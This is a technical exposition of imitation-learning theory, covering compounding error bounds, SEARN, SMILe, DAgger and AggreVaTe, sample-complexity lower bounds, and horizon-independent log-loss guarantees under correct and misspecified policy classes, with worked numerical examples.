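In the drive with the missed turn, the learner's expected extra cost was 10. If that learner drives during training, it ends up on the wrong road in one run out of ten, and the expert always answers "turn" there. After training on these answers, the learner may still miss the junction one time in ten, but it turns at the next step, so its expected extra cost falls to 0.1.

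In labeling tasks, no one has to ask an expert during training, because the training data already include the correct label for every word. That label stays correct whatever labels the tagger gave to the earlier words.

### Replacing the expert one step at a time

Let ε′ be the learner's per-step error rate on its own runs, as opposed to ε, its rate on the expert's runs. Let u be the recoverability, the most that one wrong action can add if the expert then takes over. Ross and colleagues prove that

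J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε′.

They use the letter ε for both rates, so this result usually appears as the uTε bound.

For the proof, let the learner control the first t steps of a run and the expert the rest, and call the expected cost Jₜ. Then J₀ is the expert's cost and J_T is the learner's, so

J(π) − J(π\*) = (J₁ − J₀) + (J₂ − J₁) + … + (J_T − J_{T−1}).

The two runs in the bracket Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁ differ only in who acts at step t. The learner controls all the earlier steps in both runs, so each situation is equally likely at step t in either run. The expert controls all the later steps. If the learner chooses the expert's action at step t, there is no extra cost. If it chooses another action, the extra cost is at most u, by definition. Each bracket is therefore at most u times the probability that the learner errs at step t of its own run. These probabilities add up to Tε′, which gives the bound.

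If u = 1, the bound grows in proportion to T, and it is 0.1 when T = 100 and ε′ = 0.001. If u is close to T, the bound is about T²ε′, or 10 for the same values, and it grows quadratically again.

That can happen even with the expert's help. Suppose missing the turn sends the car off a cliff, at a cost of 1 for every step of the run. Nothing the driver does afterwards matters, so the learner can easily match the expert for the other 99 steps. Its error rate on its own runs is only 0.001, but its expected extra cost is 10. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows more generally that when u is proportional to T, errors in a single state can cause a loss that grows with T², and that the learner can avoid this only if its error rate falls in proportion to 1/T.

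### How quickly the expert recovers

Ross and colleagues give *rapidly mixing* tasks as an example of recoverable ones. In these tasks, the starting situation soon stops affecting what happens once the expert is in control. If the expert takes over a car at the edge of the lane, within a few steps the car is about as likely to be in any given position as if it had started in the middle.

Suppose the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The extra cost at a step is at most this distance, because costs lie between 0 and 1. Adding up the distances gives a geometric series, so u stays below a fixed limit however long the run is. If the distance halves at each step, for example, u is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2. The table gives the resulting bounds for ε′ = 0.001.

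| Reduction in the distance per step | Limit on u, T = 100 | uTε′, T = 100 | uTε′, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 63 | 6.3 | 100 |
| None | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

As with the rare clear photographs of the lamp, a reduction of 1 percent per step makes a large difference only in long runs.

### SEARN

SEARN, which Daumé and colleagues introduced for structured prediction, is the earliest of the methods here. It starts with the expert's policy and gradually replaces it with learned classifiers.

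In each iteration, SEARN runs the current policy on the training sentences. At each word, it tries every possible label, lets the current policy label the rest of the sentence, and records the final loss. A label's excess loss is its loss minus that of the best label at that point, so a label that causes ten later mistakes counts for more than one that causes none. SEARN then trains a classifier to choose labels with low excess loss. For each decision, the new policy uses this classifier with a small probability β and otherwise follows the previous policy. Once the probability of using the expert is negligible, SEARN removes the expert from the policy.

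With β = 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T iterations, the expected loss of the final policy is at most

L(expert) + 2T ln T · ℓ_avg + (1 + ln T) · c_max/T,

where ℓ_avg is the average cost of the classifiers' choices and c_max is the expected loss of the worst possible output.

The proof depends on β being tiny, so that in any one iteration the policy rarely uses the new classifier more than once in a sentence. When the policy uses it exactly once, the expected extra loss is the classifier's average loss, which training tried to minimize. Over all the iterations, these single uses add up to the term with ℓ_avg. The last term covers sentences where the policy uses a new classifier twice or more, and sentences where it would have used the expert if the expert had not been removed.

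For T = 100, β is one in a million and the number of iterations is about 9.2 million. If each wrong label adds 1 to the loss and the classifiers err at a rate of 0.001, the term with ℓ_avg is 0.92. But c_max can be as high as 100, the loss when every label is wrong, and the last term is then 5.6. The total of 6.5 is only a little lower than the 10 that T²ε gives for behavior cloning. At T = 1,000, the total is about 22, compared with 1,000 for behavior cloning. This near-linear growth requires each mistake to add little to the total loss, as in the uTε′ bound. If one wrong label can cause more errors in the rest of the sentence, ℓ_avg may grow with T.

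Daumé and colleagues call their values for β and the number of iterations pessimistic because they assume that each new classifier always disagrees with the old policy. In practice, they choose both using held-out data.

### Forward training and SMILe

SEARN requires a known loss and the ability to try several actions from the same point. These requirements are easy to meet when processing a sentence but hard to meet when driving a car. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods that need only the expert's choice of action.

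*Forward training* learns a separate policy for each step. It trains the policy for step 1 on the starting situations, runs that policy, and trains the policy for step 2 on the situations that result. All earlier policies are final before it trains the policy for step t, so it trains that policy on the situations that will occur in use. The training error therefore estimates ε′, and the uTε′ bound applies. However, a run of 1,000 steps requires 1,000 policies, trained one after another, and the learner can't complete a run alone until the last one is ready.

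*SMILe* (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) uses a random mixture of policies instead, and training can stop after any iteration. At first, the expert makes every decision. In iteration n, SMILe trains a policy to copy the expert on runs of the current mixture, then transfers a share α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ of the decisions from the expert to that policy. When training stops, the learned policies take over the expert's remaining share. For some classes of problem, error grows near-linearly with T if α is on the order of 1/T² and training runs for on the order of T² log T iterations. For T = 100, that is tens of thousands of iterations, compared with SEARN's 9.2 million.

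The oldest policies get the largest shares. With α = 0.1 and 20 iterations, the first learned policy makes 11 percent of the final mixture's decisions, and the newest makes 1.5 percent. That first policy is plain behavior cloning, because SMILe trained it only on the expert's own runs. Ross and colleagues warn that some policies in such a mixture are worse than others and that the resulting controller may be unstable.

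### DAgger

In 2011, Ross and colleagues presented *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation), which produces a single policy with no random mixing. Its simplest form works as follows.

1. Record some expert runs and train a policy on them.
2. Let the newest policy control one or more runs.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each situation in those runs.
4. Add the situations and answers to the data from all previous rounds.
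5. Train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In one variant, the expert controls some steps in early rounds, because a poor early policy may spend its runs in situations that a better policy would never reach.

The guarantee for DAgger comes from *online learning*, in which a learner chooses a policy in each round before seeing that round's loss. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. *Follow-the-leader* is a simple strategy that always chooses the policy with the lowest total loss over the rounds so far. If the loss in each round is the disagreement with the expert in that round's runs, DAgger is following this strategy when it trains on all the data collected so far.

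Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy over all N rounds, and let γ_N be the amount by which the learner's average loss exceeds it. In each round, the learner's loss is the error rate of its current policy on that policy's own runs. These error rates average at most ε_N + γ_N, so at least one of the N policies has a rate no higher than that. Substituting it for ε′ gives

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uT(ε_N + γ_N).

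For strongly convex losses, such as squared error with a suitable penalty on large weights, γ_N shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. After about uT rounds (ignoring logarithmic factors), the extra cost is therefore at most uTε_N plus a constant. The guarantee covers the best of the N policies, or one picked at random, but not necessarily the last.

### What DAgger assumes

The bound is useful only if ε_N is small, which means that some policy available to the learner must do well in all the situations that came up during training. No available policy does in the example of the lamp with the loose connection. An expert who takes over can always label the lamp correctly, so u is 1. But the program can't detect when the lamp has changed, so its error rate on its own runs stays at 0.047 over 100 steps, however often the expert corrects it. uTε′ is therefore 4.7, the same as the number of wrong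 labels it made before.

Spencer and colleagues think an interactive expert is necessary when the learner can't represent the expert's policy and the expert never visits some situations the learner encounters. In such cases, ε_N usually can't reach zero either, and it may well exceed ε because one policy has to handle more kinds of situations. Ignoring the added constant, DAgger's bound is still better as long as ε_N is below (T/u)ε, which is 100ε when T = 100 and u = 1.

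Ross and colleagues have a theorem for DAgger with finite data, which needs on the order of u²T² rounds with a few runs each. It limits how much worse the learned policy can perform in use than in training, but it can't ensure that the policy performs well in training. For this reason, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) reasonably cautions that DAgger's bounds do not guarantee performance with finite data.

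DAgger also treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car near a cliff. If the expert goes straight once the car is over the edge, a policy that drives off immediately will agree with the expert almost all the time, and DAgger may learn it. The paper's alternative, AggreVaTe, lets the learner drive until a random moment, tries an action, and has the expert finish the run. It then trains on the total penalty over the rest of the run, so driving off the cliff counts as a very bad mistake. AggreVaTe can still fail if the expert takes a narrow cliff road that no policy available to the learner can handle. That road looks best in the training data because the expert always drives it safely.

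The expert must also be able to answer. A planning program can do so at any time, as can a large language model that corrects a smaller one's output, but people find it harder. Spencer and colleagues point out that a human expert has to give quick steering commands without seeing their effect, because the learner is controlling the car. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), switching control back and forth instead may make the system oscillate, which makes good corrections difficult. The variant HG-DAgger lets the person decide when to take over and hand back control. Other variants ask fewer questions, including several listed in *TubeDAgger* (2025) that consult the expert only when the learner seems uncertain or unsafe.

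Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, asking the expert questions gives the learner no advantage, even if the expert is always available. This result does not rule out large reductions in error on tasks where u is much smaller than T.

### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with plain supervised training and with earlier methods on two video games and the handwriting task. They trained each iterative method for 20 rounds.

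In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the learner steered a kart at fixed speed around a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off. A person provided the correct steering. Five times a second, the learner computed the steering as a linear function of the colors in a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 images.

As with the video-game car that Bagnell describes, more recorded laps did not improve supervised training, because the laps were nearly all alike. With SMILe, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. A lap has about 1,000 steps (T), so DAgger took far fewer rounds than the roughly uT in the theorem, even if u was only 1.

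In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner chose which of four buttons to press based on recent images, its last six actions and a few facts about Mario's condition. It played randomly generated stages with a 60-second limit.

Ross and colleagues describe these stages as fairly easy for an average human player. They measured how far Mario got before he died, ran out of time or finished the stage. The stages were 4,200 to 4,300 units long on average.

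Supervised training again stopped improving as the data grew. Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so never showed how to get free. With the simplest form of DAgger, Mario travelled 2,980 units on average, and this rose to 3,030 when the expert controlled half the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. The expert's help may have freed Mario when he was stuck, which would have made the data more varied. DAgger did better than SMILe and SEARN at every mixing rate tested, but Mario still covered only about 70 percent of an average stage. The learner could not see everything the expert used, so some disagreement between them was probably unavoidable.

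SMILe was at a disadvantage in the comparison with DAgger because Ross and colleagues fixed its α at 0.1 but tried ten mixing rates for SEARN and reported the best.

The 85.5 percent on the handwriting task also came from DAgger. SEARN did about as well when each new classifier completely replaced the old policy, although the same setting had been unstable in Super Mario Bros. Ross and colleagues attribute the difference to how little of the handwriting input depends on the learner's earlier choices. A wrong guess changes only the features for the previous letter, and the image of the current letter stays the same. In the game, a wrong move changes almost everything the learner sees next.

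## How many demonstrations any learner needs

The guarantees for behavior cloning and DAgger start from an error rate. They leave open how many demonstrations it takes to reach that rate, and whether a better method could get more out of the same demonstrations. In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues answered both questions for tasks with a finite number of states, S, in which the expert may follow a separate rule at each step. The expert's action in a state at step 3 then gives no hint of its action in the same state at step 4. For every method of learning from n expert runs, there is a task of this kind on which the learner earns less than the expert by an amount on the order of

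min(T, ST²/n).

The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the learner can lose at most T over T steps. Unlike the missed-turn example, this is an information-theoretic lower bound, so it applies to any learning method.

### Rare states and a trap

The hard task has one common state, S − 2 rare states and a trap. At every step outside the trap, the expert's action earns 1, and the next state is drawn independently at random. Each rare state has probability 1/(n + 1), and the common state has the remaining probability. Any other action leads to the trap, where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the run. The expert never enters the trap, so it earns a total of T.

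A learner should copy the expert in any state the recordings cover. But at any given step, each rare state is missing from all n recordings with probability (n/(n + 1))ⁿ, which is slightly more than 1/e (about 37 percent). In a missing state, the learner knows neither the expert's action nor what its own actions would do. The proof draws the expert's actions at random, so if there are two actions, no method guesses right more than half the time on average. For at least one of these random experts, a method's loss must be at least as large as its average loss over all of them.

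With n recordings, a state that the expert visits with probability x at some step adds x(1 − x)ⁿ to the chance that the learner faces an unfamiliar state there. A common state adds little because the recordings almost certainly include it, and an extremely rare one adds little because the learner hardly ever meets it. The contribution is largest at x = 1/(n + 1), where it is at most 4/(9n).

The same calculation shows that behavior cloning's expected per-step error rate over S states is at most 4S/(9n), so by Ross and Bagnell's theorem its expected loss is at most 4ST²/(9n). When the expert is deterministic, no method can therefore improve on behavior cloning's worst-case loss by more than a constant factor.

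With two actions, the best possible learner in the trap task has a per-step error rate of

ε = (S − 2)/(2(n + 1)) · (n/(n + 1))ⁿ,

and its first error is permanent. This is the learner that fails for good at a constant rate. With 12 states, an error rate of 0.001 corresponds to about 1,840 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Per-step error rate | Expected loss, T = 100 | Expected loss, T = 1,000 |
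|---|---|---|---|
| 1,840 | 0.001 | 4.9 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 0.00018 | 0.92 | 87 |
| 100,000 | 0.000018 | 0.093 | 9.2 |

Each row is a different task, because the rare states become rarer as n grows. With 10,000 demonstrations and T = 100, no method can lose less than 0.92 on average, and behavior cloning loses at most 5.3 on average on any 12-state task. To keep the loss at 0.92 when the horizon grows from 100 to 1,000 steps, the learner would need about a million demonstrations, 100 times as many.

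These numbers are large, but a program that learns from rewards alone may need far more runs. Rajaraman and colleagues compare the worst cases for imitation and reinforcement learning in their 2021 paper on the quadratic barrier. With A possible actions, a reinforcement learner's worst-case loss after n runs is on the order of √(T³SA/n). Ignoring constants, reducing the loss to 1 with 12 states, two actions and 100 steps takes 120,000 expert demonstrations or 24 million runs of reinforcement learning.

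### Why questions may not help

In the trap task, a learner gains nothing from being able to ask the expert for the right action in every state it reaches during n practice runs. If it follows the advice at every step, it ends up with n ordinary expert runs. If it departs from the advice, it falls into the trap and learns nothing more about the expert in that run. This is why, as Rajaraman and colleagues found, DAgger has no worst-case advantage over behavior cloning.

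Not even the expert could get out of the trap, so the recoverability u takes its extreme value, T. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* that when u is smaller, an interactive learner can reduce its loss to the order of uST/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner that has only recordings can still lose on the order of ST²/n.

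As with the missed turn, the recordings may not show how to recover. If the expert has a separate rule for each step, asking the expert questions can therefore reduce the worst-case loss by a factor of about 100 when T = 100 and u = 1.

### When the learner knows where its actions lead

The trap also depends on the learner not knowing where each action leads. A learner that knew this could avoid the trap even in states missing from the recordings, and would lose nothing.

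Other tasks are less easy to solve with a map, because several actions may look harmless. The 2020 paper by Rajaraman and colleagues has an algorithm for them, called MIMIC-MD, which uses the demonstrations in two halves:

1. It copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half.
2. In the second half, it finds the runs that pass through a state missing from the first half, and records how often these runs reach each state and action.
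3. It uses the known dynamics to calculate how often a candidate policy would do the same, and chooses the policy whose frequencies are closest to the expert's.

A learner using this method needs to reach familiar states, where it can choose the right action, about as often as the expert does. It doesn't need the expert's action in an unfamiliar state. A learner driving a car, for example, would need to steer back to the road.

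The loss is at most on the order of ST^(3/2)/n. A rough calculation explains the exponent. By step t, a fraction of about St/n of the expert's runs has passed through a state missing from the first half of the demonstrations. Estimating how these runs spread over S states from about n demonstrations gives a total error of about √(S · (St/n)/n), or S√t/n. Summing over T steps gives ST^(3/2)/n, which for 100 steps is a tenth of ST²/n. The paper also proves a bound of T√(S/n), which is linear in T but shrinks more slowly as n grows.

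The following year, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no method can reach linear growth without that sacrifice when there are three or more states. Every method can then lose on the order of T^(3/2)/n, even if it knows the dynamics exactly. With only two states, linear growth is possible, apart from logarithmic factors.

The hard example has an expert whose actions may be poor. If the learner knows that the expert is optimal, it can reduce the loss in that example to about T/n. For three-state tasks that give a reward only at the end, the loss falls to about 1/n, up to factors logarithmic in the horizon. When the dynamics are unknown, knowing that the expert is optimal doesn't help in the worst case, because the expert in the trap task already earns the maximum reward.

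Since the effect of appending a token is known, the ST²/n lower bound does not carry over to text as it stands.

### Counting runs instead of steps

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra removed the quadratic growth in another way, without a map and without questions to the expert. Let Π be the set of policies the learner can choose from and |Π| their number. Let R be the largest total reward in a run. The expert is deterministic, and Π is *well-specified*, which means that it contains the expert's policy. The learner picks the policy with the lowest log loss on n recorded runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, it earns less than the expert by at most

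8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where the logarithm is the natural one.

The horizon T can affect this bound only through R or |Π|. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T for a fixed set of policies. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, then R = 1. In that case, with a billion policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the learner's success rate is at most 2 percentage points below the expert's, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 100,000.

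The proof compares whole runs. Suppose for now that the learner is deterministic too, and let p be the share of the expert's runs in which the learner would have acted differently at least once. Then p is also the share of the learner's runs in which the expert would have acted differently at least once. This is because, as in the proof of the quadratic bound, if the environment's random outcomes are the same for both, the two runs are identical until the first disagreement, so either both contain one or neither does. A run without a disagreement earns the same reward as the expert's, and any other run earns at most R less. The learner's expected loss is therefore at most Rp.

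The per-step error rate on held-out recordings can't show how many mistakes a learner will make when it is in control. But a tester can use the same recordings to estimate how often the learner will make at least one mistake in a run, by counting the recordings in which it disagrees with the demonstrator at any step instead of counting the individual disagreements.

Ross and Bagnell's proof also uses p, which it bounds by Tε. The four learners with ε = 0.001 had expected costs ranging from 0.1 to 10, but all had a p of about 10 percent. Foster and colleagues bound p directly in terms of the number of demonstrations, without using ε.

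For deterministic policies, that step is a matter of elimination. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a share p of runs has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ, or at most e^(−pn), of matching all n recordings. If p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about 1 in 23,000. There are |Π| policies that might get lucky in this way, so the chance that any policy with this p or a larger one survives is at most |Π|e^(−pn). Setting that equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving policy has

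p ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The expert's policy always survives, provided that Π is well-specified, as the proof assumes. If Π doesn't contain that policy, there may be no surviving policy.

In the missed-turn example, the bad driver always misjudges the same tenth of the junctions. The chance that 100 recorded drives include none of those junctions is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The expected cost of 10 was correct for that driver, but a learner able to represent the expert would be very unlikely to make the same mistakes after 100 demonstrations.

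### From elimination to log loss

A neural network usually gives probabilities instead of a single action, so a recording rarely eliminates it outright. Foster and colleagues handle this with the *Hellinger distance*, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Its square is

D² = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²,

where the sum runs over whole sequences τ of states and actions, and P and Q are their probabilities under the expert and the learner.

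Take one expert run and multiply together the probabilities that the learner gave to the expert's actions. Call the product w. The learner's total log loss on the run is −log w, so training on log loss one step at a time is the same as maximizing the probability of whole runs. If the expert is deterministic, the learner follows the expert's choices throughout its own run with probability E[w], the average of w over expert runs. The chance that it departs somewhere is p = 1 − E[w], while D² = 2(1 − E[√w]). Since

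1 − w = (1 − √w)(1 + √w) ≤ 2(1 − √w),

it follows that p ≤ D².

The remaining step is to show that low log loss makes D² small. Over n independent runs, the product of all the √w averages (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). The expert's own policy gives a product of exactly 1, so the policy with the lowest log loss must have a product of at least 1. A policy far from the expert reaches 1 with probability at most e^(−nD²/2). Allowing for |Π| policies as before gives D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, so the loss is at most 2R log(|Π|/δ)/n, which is within the published bound.

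Counting policies gives a loose bound for large networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so log|Π| is about 11 billion. The bound therefore exceeds R, the largest possible loss, until there are about 90 billion demonstrations, each a complete run. Finer measures count nearly identical policies as one, but the theorem is more useful for showing how the loss depends on the horizon than for predicting how large the loss will be.

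### One rule for every step

The theorem is consistent with the trap task, where every learner's loss grows with T², because |Π| grows with T. With S states, A actions and a separate rule for each step, there are A^(ST) deterministic policies, so log|Π| = ST log A. With R = T, the theorem's bound becomes a constant times ST² log A/n, apart from a small term in δ, and so grows with T² like the lower bound.

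If the expert instead follows one rule at every step, there are only A^S policies, so log|Π| no longer depends on the horizon and the bound grows like (ST log A)/n. One factor of T in the quadratic bound therefore comes from how much reward a mistake can lose, and the other from how many separate rules the learner must infer from the same n runs.

Sharing a rule across steps makes a large difference even in the trap task. If the expert's action in a rare state is the same at every step, the learner needs to see that state only once in the demonstrations, and each run of 100 steps gives 100 chances to see it. The most harmful states are then those with a probability of about 1/(nT) per step, rather than about 1/n. The table compares the two versions of the task for 12 states, two actions and 10,000 demonstrations, each with the rare states at their most harmful frequency. The guarantee is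 Foster and colleagues' bound with δ = 0.05.

| Expert's rule | Loss no method can avoid, T = 100 | Guarantee, T = 100 | Loss no method can avoid, T = 1,000 | Guarantee, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each step | 0.92 | 61 | 87 | None below the maximum of 1,000 |
| Same at every step | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 9 |

When the horizon grows tenfold, the unavoidable loss grows by a factor of 94 in the first row and 10 in the second.

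Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound holds in both rows. In the second row, longer runs contain more examples of the same rule, so ε falls to the order of S/(nT) and T²ε becomes ST/n. An argument that keeps ε fixed as T grows omits this decrease in ε.

Rajaraman and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2021 for experts who choose actions by a linear formula in d known features. The loss of behavior cloning grows like dT²/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the formula has separate weights for each step, but only like dT/n when the weights are the same at every step.

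A transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, applies the same weights at every position in a text. It belongs with the shared rules in this respect, and a text ten times as long doesn't require ten times as many weights. Bounds that count states are useless for a transformer because every different text is a separate state, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. A bound in terms of log|Π| can still be meaningful because the network doesn't learn each state separately.

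But sharing weights does not guarantee that log|Π| stays the same as texts get longer. A policy that must track a plot over 100,000 tokens may need a larger network than one that writes a single sentence. In that case, the bound again depends on the horizon, through |Π|.

### A loss that grows with T for every learner

When rewards come at every step, no learner can in general do better than error that grows linearly with the number of steps, T. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound on the order of T/n for n demonstrations, using a task with only two states. The bound holds whether the learner can query the expert or only has recordings.

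A construction that Rajaraman and colleagues use for known dynamics shows how such a bound can arise. Each run starts in a rare state with probability 1/(n + 1) and never leaves its starting state, whatever the learner does. At each of the T steps, only the expert's action earns a reward. The learner knows everything about the expert except which of two actions the expert takes in the rare state. With probability greater than 1/e, none of the n demonstrations includes that state, so the learner has to guess and is wrong half the time. If it guesses wrong, it loses all T rewards whenever a later run starts there. The expected loss is therefore at least T/(2e(n + 1)), or about 0.018 for 100 steps and 1,000 demonstrations.

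Knowing where each action leads doesn't help here, since every action leads back to the same state. Being able to ask the expert questions doesn't help either, because the learner can't choose where a run starts and has to wait for the rare state to come up. Yet an expert who took over after a wrong action would lose nothing more, so u = 1, which makes the task as forgiving as possible by the usual measure.

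In this task, the learner is wrong at every step for the same reason, not because one mistake leads to another, and the expected loss is Tε instead of T²ε. The steps of a run are also so closely related that longer runs give no extra information about the rule. The whole-run argument still applies because a run with 100 mistakes counts as one bad run.

With S states, the same construction gives a lower bound of ST/n. For a rule shared across steps, behavior cloning already comes within a factor of about log A of that bound, so interaction can't improve the growth with T in the worst case. The kart did keep falling off the track until DAgger supplied corrections, but its steering was a linear function of a coarse image, which probably could not reproduce a person's driving exactly. The theorem doesn't cover misspecified sets of policies or steering by continuous angles, where an exact match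 is out of reach.

### Experts who vary their choices

If the expert chooses at random, a learner can earn less than the expert even if it stays in familiar states, because it can only estimate the expert's probabilities. Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin at each of 100 steps to choose between left, which earns 1, and right, which earns 0. The expert earns 50 on average. A learner with 1,000 recordings copies the observed frequencies, which differ from one half by about 0.016 at a typical step. These deviations partly cancel over 100 steps, and the learner's expected total is typically about 0.16 above or below the expert's.

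Now suppose a single toss at the start decides the whole run, with left earning 100 and right earning nothing. The deviation of 0.016 is then multiplied by 100, so the learner's expected total is typically off by about 1.6. No method can reliably avoid errors of this size, because 1,000 tosses don't determine a coin's bias any more closely.

Foster and colleagues' bound for random experts reflects this difference. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is

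σ√(log|Π|/n) + R log|Π|/n,

where σ² is the variance that the expert's own random choices add to its total reward. In the first example σ is 5, and in the second it is 50. The first term shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. But σ is zero for an expert who randomizes only between equally good actions. Two phrasings that serve a reader equally well would add nothing to σ, whereas a random choice between a right and a wrong answer could add a lot.

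This slower rate appears to conflict with another 2020 result. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that copying the observed action frequencies, and choosing uniformly in states missing from the demonstrations, loses at most on the order of ST² log n/n. Their bound covers random experts and does not depend on the number of actions. A proof that compares action probabilities one state at a time would give a much worse rate, because estimating those probabilities takes many demonstrations when there are many actions.

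Averaging over all the datasets the learner might have received avoids the problem. On average, copying the frequencies is equivalent to repeating the action from the first recording that visited the current state at the current step. That action is a random draw from the expert's probabilities, so in familiar states the learner does exactly as well as the expert on average. Any average shortfall comes from unfamiliar states.

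Both results hold in the coin example. The learner is as likely to end up 0.16 above the expert as 0.16 below, so its average loss over many datasets is zero. Training one model on one dataset gives a single draw from that spread, and a bound that holds with high probability has to cover a bad draw.

### Walker2d, BeamRider and text

Foster and colleagues also tested whether longer horizons make copying harder in practice. They trained learners with log loss on different numbers of expert runs and compared the results across horizons. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to walk, and the Atari game BeamRider. The experts were neural networks trained on the tasks, so another network could plausibly represent their policies.

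If total reward is scaled to the same range at every horizon, the theorem predicts that the loss won't grow with the horizon as long as the policy doesn't become more complex. On that scale, a total loss that grew with T² would still grow in proportion to T. For a given number of expert runs, the loss hardly depended on the horizon in Walker2d and was slightly smaller at longer horizons in BeamRider. One likely reason is that a longer run gives the learner more labeled situations from which to learn a rule that applies at every step, as in the shared version of the trap task.

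The text experiment used transformers that generate strings of correctly matched brackets, a simple stand-in for language in which each closing bracket depends on earlier ones, sometimes much earlier. The results were less clear than those for the robot and the game. This is compatible with the theorem, since longer strings can have deeper nesting and may need a more complex policy, which would raise log|Π|. But the less clear results also make the bracket experiment weaker evidence for horizon-independent learning than the other two, although it is the closest of the three to what a language model does.

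## Error growth when the model cannot represent the data source

To write correctly matched brackets, a transformer has to keep track of every open bracket. If it is too small to do this for deeply nested strings, no setting of its weights gives the expert's policy. Its policy class is then misspecified, and the horizon-independent guarantee for log loss no longer holds. Foster and colleagues left a thorough study of this case to later work. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found that the error of log-loss training can then grow in proportion to T, even with unlimited data.

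### Where misspecification comes from

A model may be unable to represent its data source because its capacity is limited. *Distillation* trains a small student model to copy a large teacher, and the student may have too few weights to match the teacher exactly. Pretraining may have the same problem, because a model of fixed size has to fit text by millions of people on many subjects.

A learner of any size also fails to match an expert who has more information, as in the Super Mario Bros. experiment. Similarly, a policy based only on the current situation can't copy an expert who acts on what happened earlier.

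### The approximation factor

Rohatgi and colleagues ask how much further the learned policy is from the expert than the closest policy in the set is. They measure this with the squared Hellinger distance D² over whole sequences, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that have no sequence in common.

The *approximation factor* is the smallest number C for which

D²(learned policy, expert) ≤ C · min D²(π, expert) + statistical error,

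where the minimum is over all policies π in the set, and the statistical error shrinks to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. If C is 1, enough data will make the learned policy as good as the best one available. If C grows with T, longer sequences can make the learned policy worse even when the best available policy stays equally close to the expert.

### How log loss selects the worse model

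To show that C can grow with T, Rohatgi and colleagues construct a problem with only two models to choose from. In a simplified version, an expert fills in forms with 100 boxes each. One form in 1,000 is red. The expert puts a cross in every box on red forms and a tick in every box on the others.

Model A fills in ordinary forms perfectly, but on a red form it chooses between a tick and a cross at random for each box. Model B fills in red forms perfectly, but on 6 percent of ordinary forms it puts a cross in the first box. A therefore gets about 1 form in 1,000 wrong, while B gets 60 wrong.

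Log-loss training nevertheless selects B. On a red form, A gives each correct cross a probability of one half, so its loss is 100 × log 2 = 69.3, or 0.0693 averaged over all forms. B's loss on an ordinary form is −log 0.94 = 0.0619, or 0.0618 averaged over all forms. More data would only make the choice of B more certain.

A usually fails on a red form within the first box or two, but its log loss keeps growing with every further box. The squared Hellinger distance counts the form as a single failure, however many boxes it has. As forms get longer, B can be even worse and still have a lower log loss than A.

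| Boxes per form (T) | Forms A gets wrong | Forms B can get wrong before A has the lower log loss | B's D² at that point, as a multiple of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 293 |

In general, if the best available policy is at distance ε from the expert, log-loss training can produce a policy whose squared distance from the expert is on the order of min(1, ε²T). Here ε is a distance, no longer the per-step error rate.

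Foster and colleagues have a guarantee for misspecified sets, but it uses a different measure, the χ² divergence, which becomes enormous when a model gives far too little probability to something the expert does. For model A and forms with 100 boxes, the divergence is about 10²⁷, so the guarantee is useless here.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the approximation factor of log-loss training. With probability at least 1 − δ, the factor is at most on the order of (T log W)/δ, where W is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for a token and a model's probability for it. In the example, W is 2. If a model can give a token zero probability, W and the worst-case factor are both infinite. A single such token in the recordings makes the model's log loss infinite, which rules the model out in training even if it is otherwise good.

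### Limiting the influence of a single run

The δ in that limit reflects bad luck in small datasets. With 100 training forms of 100 boxes each, about nine in ten datasets contain no red form, and training on them selects A. But if a dataset contains one red form, A's total loss is 69.3, while a version of B that fails on half of all ordinary forms has a total loss of 99 × log 2 = 68.6, so training would select that version of B.

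Rohatgi and colleagues split the data, train a model on each part, and compare the models on data they set aside. This removes δ from the approximation factor, leaving about T log W. They use the *ρ-estimator*, a method from statistics, for the comparison because a single unusual run must not be able to decide it.

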